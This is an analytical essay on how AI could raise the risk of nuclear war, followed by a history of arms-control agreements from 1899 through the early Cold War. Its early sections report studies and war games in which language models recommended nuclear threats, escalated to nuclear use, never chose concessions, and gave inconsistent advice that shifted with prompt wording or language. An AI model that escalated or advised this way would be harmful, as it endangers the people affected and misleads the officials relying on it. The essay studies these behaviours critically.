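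But faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If software cuts an assessment from ten minutes to one, the leader has nine more minutes to think. That benefit disappears if the leader fears that waiting will mean losing the weapons. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a state's forces could survive a first strike, because a government whose submarines could still retaliate a week later can wait.

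### Advice that nobody checks

After a border clash, a president's staff might ask a language model to rank the possible responses. The top-ranked option includes a nuclear threat. The staff have only an hour, so they put that option on the first page and build two alternatives around it. The president picks one of the three and regards the decision as entirely human. The model has influenced the decision without anyone breaking the pledge, made in some form by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

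People sometimes defer to machines in this way. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

The most thorough test of what models would advise is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, five times each with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

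The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a reasoned recommendation and could not tell that the next run might contradict it.

One part of the study tested the models' advice on arms control. Two of the models declined to cooperate with agreements about 70 percent of the time. That probably overstates their opposition, because their only options were to cooperate or not. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let models reject both options. Of the 24 answers, 14 rejected both, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

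The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether human advisers would recommend threats less often or answer more consistently.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Other researchers have run models through simulated crises. The best-known early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the GPT-4 era. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the set-up, in which eight imaginary countries, each run by a model, spent 14 simulated days choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

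Payne's games, published in February 2026, are more elaborate. In each game, two players, each run by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash, led nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention.

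In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Sixteen games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and players reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

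GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them.

The rules of the game explain some of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Restraint therefore tended to lose territory, and civilian deaths did not count towards the result. A random "accident" rule also made some nuclear moves more escalatory than the ones chosen. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that this rule caused two of the three strategic wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less escalatory action, though one of those actions was already a large nuclear campaign.

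Dustin League and William Dawson got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their models also played two nuclear-armed states, but could write their own moves and set their own goals. The crisis ended without war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

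*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that irrelevant details can affect whether a model launches a strike. Nine models advised a country that could destroy its rival with no possibility of retaliation, and they were told that its leaders expected to win. Five of the models launched in most runs under every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time when the two countries were level and the prompt was in English, but only 17 percent when the same prompt was in Japanese.

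None of these four experiments had human players. Payne cites an earlier comparison with national-security experts, in which models could be more aggressive than the experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American students in four simulations, none of them a nuclear crisis. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, then, the models were poor guides to what these students would do. Both models and students chose more severe actions as the simulations went on, so escalation over time is not unique to machines.

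Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear crises with war games, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data about models, not human leaders. They suspect that models escalate because strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from models' training data. League and Dawson's result suggests instead that models escalate because of the goals the game sets. Both explanations could be partly right.

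Real leaders have allies, generals who can object and families who would die, and no government is known to let a language model command its nuclear forces, so Payne's 95 percent should not be read as a forecast. The more useful result is that the same model can go from restraint to nuclear use when someone changes its goal, its deadline or even its language. In a real crisis, tired officials would set all three, perhaps without realising how much they mattered. Matlin (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that war games using language models should not inform policy without an auditable safety case, meaning documented evidence that they are safe to rely on. That seems a sensible minimum for using language models to give advice in a crisis too.

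### False alarms near nuclear forces

Nuclear warning systems have failed before. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed exercise data into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm.

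AI could make such errors harder to catch if the two sides' systems react to each other. Suppose one state's software detects that a rival's missile trucks have left their bases and raises its estimate of the chance of war. The state sends its submarines to sea as a precaution. The rival's software detects the submarines and recommends dispersing more trucks. When those trucks move, the first state's software raises its estimate again. Both systems report real movements, so checking the radars would not reveal the mistake.

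Under the accident rule in Payne's games, each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating further than the player intended, and only that player knew when this was an accident. At those rates, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such moves is between 64 and 96 percent, and accidents happened in 86 percent of his games. The rates are invented, and real ones are probably much lower, but even a small risk adds up over a long crisis.

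### Attacking before a rival gets ahead

The commitment problem returns when a state believes that its rival is about to gain a lasting lead in AI. In a hypothetical case, spies report that a rival's new data centre will soon train a system that could disable the state's nuclear forces. The report is uncertain, but proof might come too late, so the state sabotages the data centre. The rival traces the attack and retaliates against power stations, and a war begins even though the system might never have worked.

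The decision to attack depends on how likely the leader thinks a rival is to gain lasting dominance. Suppose the state would lose 100 points if that happened, and an attack would halve the chance of it. If *p* is the leader's estimate of that chance, the attack is worth 50*p* points before counting retaliation. If retaliation would do 20 points of damage, attacking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 40 percent. Against a weak rival whose retaliation would do only 5 points of damage, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 10 percent.

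The history of nuclear programmes broadly fits this. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, when the United States joined in. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the factors that could make such an attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI infers from this research that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, warning them about its importance could raise the risk.

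Karl Mueller similarly argues in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues that a leader who thought a rival was close to being able to launch a disarming first strike might attack, even if AI could never make such a strike possible.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, because they would be in danger whether it succeeded or its developers lost control of it.

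Rivals could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals are already in this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

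The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear power has to carry out its threat only after an attack, which would be obvious. Under the sabotage proposal, a state has to attack first, based on its judgment of what a rival's software will soon be able to do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a RAND newsletter, objects that there is no obvious point at which to attack and that intelligence is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that expected to finish before its rivals could react would also have a strong reason to hurry.

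*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. A secret attack also does little to deter others if nobody knows who carried it out.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have partial answers. They want rivals to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Mueller, by contrast, lists hardening and hiding AI facilities among the ways to discourage attack. Both positions make sense, but they conflict because protecting a project makes an attack less likely to succeed while also making rivals more afraid of a project they could no longer stop.

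The proposal is right that data centres are vulnerable and that nuclear-armed rivals would not calmly accept permanent inferiority, but it is much less convincing as a way to keep the peace by itself. Its designers dismiss a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify it, yet their scheme needs shared thresholds, a ban on fortification and some access for inspectors. At best, fear of sabotage would give rivals another reason to negotiate these terms.

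### Could AI make war less likely?

AI might also prevent wars by helping leaders understand the world better. In Fearon's bargaining problem, two states could not agree on how to divide 100 points because each put its chance of winning a war at 65 percent. If better analysis lowered both estimates to 58 percent, each would expect only 48 points from fighting after the costs of war, so they could settle.

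Sarah Kreps argues along these lines in the RAND volume. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, because nobody then knows what a rival has. In her view, a faster and more open race could shorten that period, and the technology might improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which states in a fierce race have strong reasons to avoid. And better information can reassure one state while frightening its rival, because a system that shows that the rival's missiles are still in their bases also shows where to aim.

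Relying on human judgment also carries risks. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, while stressed crew members reported that it was descending. Better software, or more trust in the software they had, might have prevented the disaster. The computer was right in this case but wrong in the 1983 warning that Petrov doubted, so the safest arrangement is probably for people and software to check each other against separate evidence. A rival's fast weapons could leave too little time for those checks.

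James Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability that has restrained nuclear powers. An attacker could not test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, disconnected computers and other ways of delivering its weapons. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will make a successful first strike possible. They are less reassuring about accidents, because mutual vulnerability would make a mistaken launch terrible for both sides.

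### Which dangers are shared?

Accidental nuclear war is the clearest shared danger. A large exchange would devastate both countries, whichever had the better AI. Past false alarms show that the risk existed long before AI, and how much AI adds to it is uncertain. Even if rivals disagree about how much, they can see that both would gain from keeping untested software out of warning and launch decisions, or from telling each other quickly about accidents.

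Rivals share the danger of losing time for diplomacy only when each can badly hurt the other. In the war against Iran, fast targeting put Iran's leaders and forces in far more danger than those of the United States. Washington therefore has little selfish reason to slow its targeting against weaker enemies, but a strong one to preserve time for talks in a crisis with China or Russia.

Bad advice from AI is a more mixed case. A government can test its own systems and train its own staff without a treaty, and it would benefit from doing so even if its rival did not. But these steps would not protect it if its rival acted on bad advice. Both sides therefore have some reason to share testing methods and warnings about known failures, as long as this does not reveal how their military systems work.

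A lasting lead in AI mainly threatens the side that is behind. The leader may see that lead as its best protection and will not give it up merely because the laggard is afraid. Both sides are in danger if the laggard can sabotage the leader's project or start a war that both would regret, or if developers might lose control of the system they are racing to build. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding such risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But these risks give the leader a reason to accept limits only if it takes them seriously, whereas a nuclear accident would hurt it whatever it believes about future AI.

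## Which limits on weapons held before 1945?

Between 1899 and 1939, governments tried to limit poison gas, aerial bombing, submarine warfare and the size of navies. The ban on gas collapsed in the First World War but held between the main European enemies in the Second. Limits on bombing and submarines failed in both wars, and limits on battleships lasted about fourteen years. These agreements are better evidence of what rivals will accept than games with invented payoffs, although there were few agreements and each outcome had several causes.

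### Poison gas

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in 1899, committed its parties not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a state that was not a party joined either side. States gave up little by agreeing, because no army yet had such shells, and the aversion to poison was ancient. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused to sign. He argued that nobody could judge a weapon that did not exist, and that choking soldiers was no crueller than drowning sailors with a torpedo. Britain joined only in August 1907.

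The rule against gas needed no inspectors, because an army attacked with effective gas would know it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes three early attacks that were ineffective. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops, who suffered no ill effects. In January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, but the cold stopped the gas from spreading.

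On 22 April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of canisters and let the wind carry chlorine into the opposing trenches. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues) puts the release at 150 tons and the casualties at no fewer than 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. Germany argued that the declaration did not cover the attack because canisters were not projectiles. Harold Tennant, a British war office minister, told Parliament that the declaration was obviously aimed at the spread of gas, whatever the means (Hansard, 1915). Germany had already fired gas shells, though it could claim that gas was not their "sole object" because the shells used against the British also scattered shrapnel.

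Better drafting would probably not have saved the rule. By the spring of 1915 both sides were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and neither knew how little gas would help. Germany also feared that France would get an effective gas weapon first, and mistaken newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. Britain answered with chlorine at Loos that September, and the wind blew some of it back over British lines. By 1918 the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead.

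The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, however an army released it, along with bacteriological weapons. Experts at the League of Nations then developed a broader principle, which came to define forbidden chemicals by their purpose, according to The Trench, a website on chemical disarmament. *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* (Maskell, 2026) notes that the protocol did not forbid states to develop or make gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. In practice it was a promise not to use gas first, and governments kept stockpiles to deter anyone who might.

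That promise did little to protect countries that could not retaliate. Italy had ratified the protocol in 1928, but from December 1935 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but the sanctions did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China, which had no gas of its own. Scharre and Lamberth call the amounts small. That probably understates Japan's use, since the Japanese historian Yoshiaki Yoshimi found evidence in army records that Japanese forces used gas hundreds of times in the battle for Wuhan in 1938 alone.

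Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in the Holocaust. Yet apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland, none of the four states used gas on the battlefield in Europe, even as they destroyed one another's cities.

The historian Ulf Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, argues that scholars have underestimated how close the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with it. They advised that gas would not be decisive and would bring retaliation, and he reluctantly gave up the idea. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros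 told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too, and this mistaken belief may have been part of what restrained Germany.

The United States had not ratified the protocol and did not use gas either. *Chemical Warfare* (Brown, 1968) examines political, military, economic and psychological restraints on American policy. Several causes seem more likely than one, since the protocol did not bind the United States, and Japan had little means of reaching American cities with gas.

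### Bombing from the air

The Hague conference of 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. Its delegates were unsure what the new aircraft could do, and feared attacks on undefended cities far behind the front. William Crozier, an American delegate, argued for the time limit because later aircraft might be accurate enough to hit military targets and shorten wars. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign it, though both accepted a separate rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means".

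Within a month of the outbreak of war in 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to make 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people. The raids had little military effect, but they convinced many British leaders that bombing could break a country's morale. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect.

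Draft rules written at The Hague in 1923 would have forbidden bombing meant to terrorise civilians, as well as attacks on military targets that crews could not hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, crews could still have bombed towns if they reasonably presumed that the enemy forces there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules. The underlying difficulty was that factories, ports and railway stations were in or near cities. People on the ground could see where a bomb had landed but not what the crew had been aiming at, so a badly aimed attack on a factory looked much like a deliberate attack on the houses around it.

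When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt appealed to the European governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on condition that their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily and said this was lawful because the city had defences. Poland could do little in return beyond one air attack on a factory in Germany.

Germany treated Britain differently. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on British warships unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but avoided targets on land where civilians might die. This restraint lasted about eight months.

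On 14 May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories in German cities, including Hamburg, Cologne and Essen. Its stated targets were military, but a 1941 British study of aerial photographs found that only one in three crews who thought they had hit their target had come within five miles of it. Germany's early raids on Britain also had military targets, and only Hitler could order attacks on civilians in reprisal. On the night of 24 August, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and in September Germany began the Blitz.

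Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse to accident, miscalculation and emotion, with each side believing that it was only retaliating. That explains the timing well, but Britain had by then been bombing German towns for three months, and the defeat of France had left it few other ways to attack Germany. In February 1942 Britain deliberately made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of its bombers. The crews who lost their way in August 1940 therefore probably only hastened a breakdown that would have come anyway.

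### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship had to stop and search an enemy merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. German submarines abandoned this practice in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the war. Britain, which depended on imported food, afterwards wanted to abolish submarines. France refused because submarines gave a weaker navy a way to threaten a stronger one.

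The compromise restricted how navies used submarines. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. A protocol of 1936 opened the rule to every state, and nearly fifty, including Germany, had accepted it by 1939.

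A submarine that obeyed this rule lost most of what made it useful. It was slow and fragile and relied on staying hidden, but to stop a ship it had to surface, where one hit from a merchant ship's gun could leave it unable to dive. The merchant ship could also radio for aircraft or destroyers while the submarine waited. The standard German type carried about 45 men in a cramped hull, so it had no room for another crew and no sailors to spare for taking a captured ship to port.

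The rule began to fail on the first day of Britain's war, when a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The captain had apparently mistaken it for an armed ship. Germany denied responsibility and blamed Britain, so who had broken the rule remained in public dispute, even though hundreds of witnesses had survived.

Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, from October 1939, encouraged them to ram. Each step was reasonable self-defence, but each made surfacing more dangerous for submarines and let Germany argue that merchant ships were now part of the fighting. Germany loosened its restrictions in stages and in August 1940 declared the waters around Britain a zone where its submarines could sink almost any ship on sight. Britain had given its own submarines similar permission off Norway that April.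 The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

An episode in September 1942 showed the danger of following the rule. After sinking the British troopship *Laconia*, a German submarine took survivors aboard, towed others in lifeboats, displayed a red cross and broadcast its position, offering not to attack any ship that came to help. An American aircraft bombed the submarine anyway. Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered his captains to stop rescuing survivors. The Nuremberg judges found that he had broken the 1936 protocol but did not base his sentence on those breaches, because Britain and the United States had fought in much the same way.

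### Law, military culture or fear of reprisal?

Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, compares these three kinds of restraint in the Second World War. He argues that neither the balance of power nor international norms best explains what governments wanted. In his account, the decisive influence was the organisational culture of each military service, meaning its beliefs and customs about how to fight. The comparison between Britain and Germany gives each explanation something to predict:

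| Limit | Law in 1939 | Ability to retaliate in kind | Military culture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas | Clear treaty against its use | Strong on both sides | Neither army had built its plans around gas | Held |
| No bombing of civilians | General rules only | Strong on both sides | Britain's air force favoured bombing an enemy's homeland, Germany's mainly supported its army | Failed in 1940 |
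| No sinking of merchant ships without warning | The most detailed treaty | Weak for Britain, since Germany had little ocean trade to attack | German submariners had prepared to attack trade, British ones mainly to attack warships | Failed within a year |

Stronger law did not always bring more restraint. The submarine rule was the most detailed of the three and had wide support, yet violations began at once, while restraint on bombing lasted for months without a specific treaty. Law probably helped with gas by giving both sides a simple rule to follow, since any gas attack would break it, whereas a bomb that missed a factory might or might not break a rule.

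Fear of reprisal explains which countries became victims. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, and Poland could barely bomb Germany. But fear of reprisal does not explain why Britain and Germany gave up restraint on bombing and not on gas, since each could retaliate with both.

Military culture accounts for that difference better. The British air force had prepared for a bombing campaign and believed it would work, while few generals thought gas would win them a battle. It also fits the fact that Britain widened the bombing to German industry first. But each service's culture partly reflected its country's position. An island with a small army had good reason to invest in bombers, and a country with a weak surface fleet had good reason to invest in submarines. The United States Navy is a harder case for Legro's theory, because it had trained its submarines mainly to fight warships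 but turned them against merchant shipping on the first day of its war.

Most plausibly, fear of reprisal made restraint possible, and restraint lasted only where commanders expected to gain little by ending it. If so, any limit on AI-enabled targeting is less likely to last, because commanders already value such targeting highly.

### The Washington treaty

The naval treaties limited what states could build in peacetime, so states did not have to comply with them under the pressures of battle. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battleships that they could hardly afford. Japan's navy alone took about a third of the government's budget in 1921.

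Under the Washington treaty of 1922, the five main naval powers limited the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Total tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty scrapped many ships, agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years, and limited any built later to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

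The ratio mattered to Japan because its planners believed an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 percent of American tonnage, the American fleet would be only 43 percent stronger (100/70 = 1.43). At 60 percent, it would be 67 percent stronger. Japan's delegates held out for 70 percent, but American codebreakers read their telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60.

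Japan, the weaker rival, accepted an unequal limit because an unlimited building race would have been worse. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, knew that Japan could not win such a race against a much richer country. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made it harder for their fleets to fight near Japan.

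No inspectors checked compliance with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman explain that battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them in time for rivals to respond. In 1932 the British Admiralty saw no need for inspections to establish the number of a rival's ships or the size of their guns. It thought spies would miss small excesses in tonnage but easily notice large ones.

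The Admiralty was right about the number of ships but too confident about their size. Germany told Britain that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, but it displaced nearly 42,000. After the treaty limits expired, Japan built the *Yamato* in great secrecy. It displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. American intelligence knew that Japan was building new battleships but underestimated them for years. Limits on the number of ships were therefore much easier to check than limits on each ship's power.

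The treaty also shifted competition to smaller warships. It limited each of these to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their total tonnage, so the navies began building cruisers right up to the limit for each ship. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. The London treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits.

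The London treaty caused a political crisis in Japan. Many naval officers regarded it as a humiliation, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed it through. Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and by 1934 its government was demanding equality with Britain and the United States. When they refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan had not needed to cheat on the number of its battleships, because it could leave legally once its leaders no longer thought the limits worthwhile.

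Coe and Vaynman reasonably count the treaties as a partial success. Governments spent less on large warships for over a decade, even though they went on arming in other ways.

### Why armies and aircraft escaped limits

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces for years and agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much a rival could see without inspectors. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. In the 1930s, photographs of airfields revealed little about a rival's reserves or how fast its industry could grow. Military AI is much more like aircraft than battleships in this respect.

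Inspections could have filled the gap, but they would have exposed weaknesses, an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy did not want outsiders to see the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked it, and an inspection might have shown the French that the promise was worth little. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. France, however, would not accept limits on armies or aircraft without inspections.

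These documents are good evidence that fear of exposure influenced British and American policy, but they do not show that inspections alone would have produced a deal. Even perfect inspections would not have settled how large each army should be. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, Germany demanded the same rights as other states, while France wanted to stay stronger than Germany, which had a much larger population. Hitler's government walked out in October 1933.

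### Cheating that everyone knew about

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and prohibited conscription, tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Allied inspectors worked in Germany for most of the 1920s. Coe and Vaynman note that even French officials, who tended to be strict, admitted that the inspections worked, and that British officials worried about what they would miss once the inspectors left.

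The inspectors oversaw the destruction of most of Germany's heavy weapons. But they could not inspect other countries, where some of the most important evasion took place. In the Soviet Union, the German army trained pilots and tank crews and tested gas, and a German-backed firm in the Netherlands designed submarines.

Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles are the standard example of cheating that other governments knew about and tolerated. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on Germany's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union, and a former German chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced it in parliament. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors a few weeks later. France had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 over unpaid reparations, and the occupation had been expensive and had isolated France diplomatically. Many people in Britain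 had come to think the treaty too harsh, and the violations still looked small.

In the repeated game, detection deters cheating only because punishment follows. Germany was likely to be caught but faced little punishment. It also had less to lose by cheating than an ordinary party to a treaty, since the victors had imposed the limits and had not disarmed as much themselves.

Hitler announced in March 1935 that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested. In June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage and permitted the submarines that Versailles had banned. British leaders hoped that Germany would keep a limit it had accepted freely, but Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

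## Which limits have held since 1945?

The first attempt to limit a weapon after 1945 was the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission that the United States would give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took charge of atomic energy everywhere. The plan failed within months, and later agreements were much less ambitious. Most of them have restrained the states that joined, but since February 2026 no treaty has capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

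### The Baruch Plan

The authority would have owned or managed every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. Robert Oppenheimer and the other experts behind this arrangement doubted that inspectors alone would be enough, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Under their arrangement, any national enrichment plant would have been a violation, so nobody would have had to work out what it was for.

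The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch wanted the authority to control the world's uranium before the United States destroyed its roughly nine bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a treaty banning the bomb, the destruction of all stocks within three months, and then a system of control. Baruch's sequence would have let foreign officials survey Soviet mines and factories while American bombers could still attack them. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and Gromyko's sequence would have required the United States to give up its monopoly without knowing whether such work was under way.

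Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union expected to lose most UN votes in 1946, so it saw the veto as essential protection. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch was wrong to press the point, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union could veto it there.

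A compromise on sequence or the veto would probably not have produced an agreement. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Truman told Baruch that the United States should not give up its weapons until it was sure nobody else could arm. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, ended the monopoly that the United States had offered to trade away.

### Limits that satellites could check

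Coe and Vaynman find that the trade-off between transparency and security affected nearly every superpower negotiation of the Cold War. Most of the resulting agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

The early talks between the United States and the Soviet Union fit this pattern. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. By 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests had stalled over inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from a distance.

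Satellites widened the range of weapons that rivals could monitor in this way. By the late 1960s each side could count the other's missile silos, which take a long time to dig and cannot move, and could watch its shipyards for new submarines. In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements, known together as SALT I. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide the weapons they were monitoring, and neither agreement provided for inspectors.

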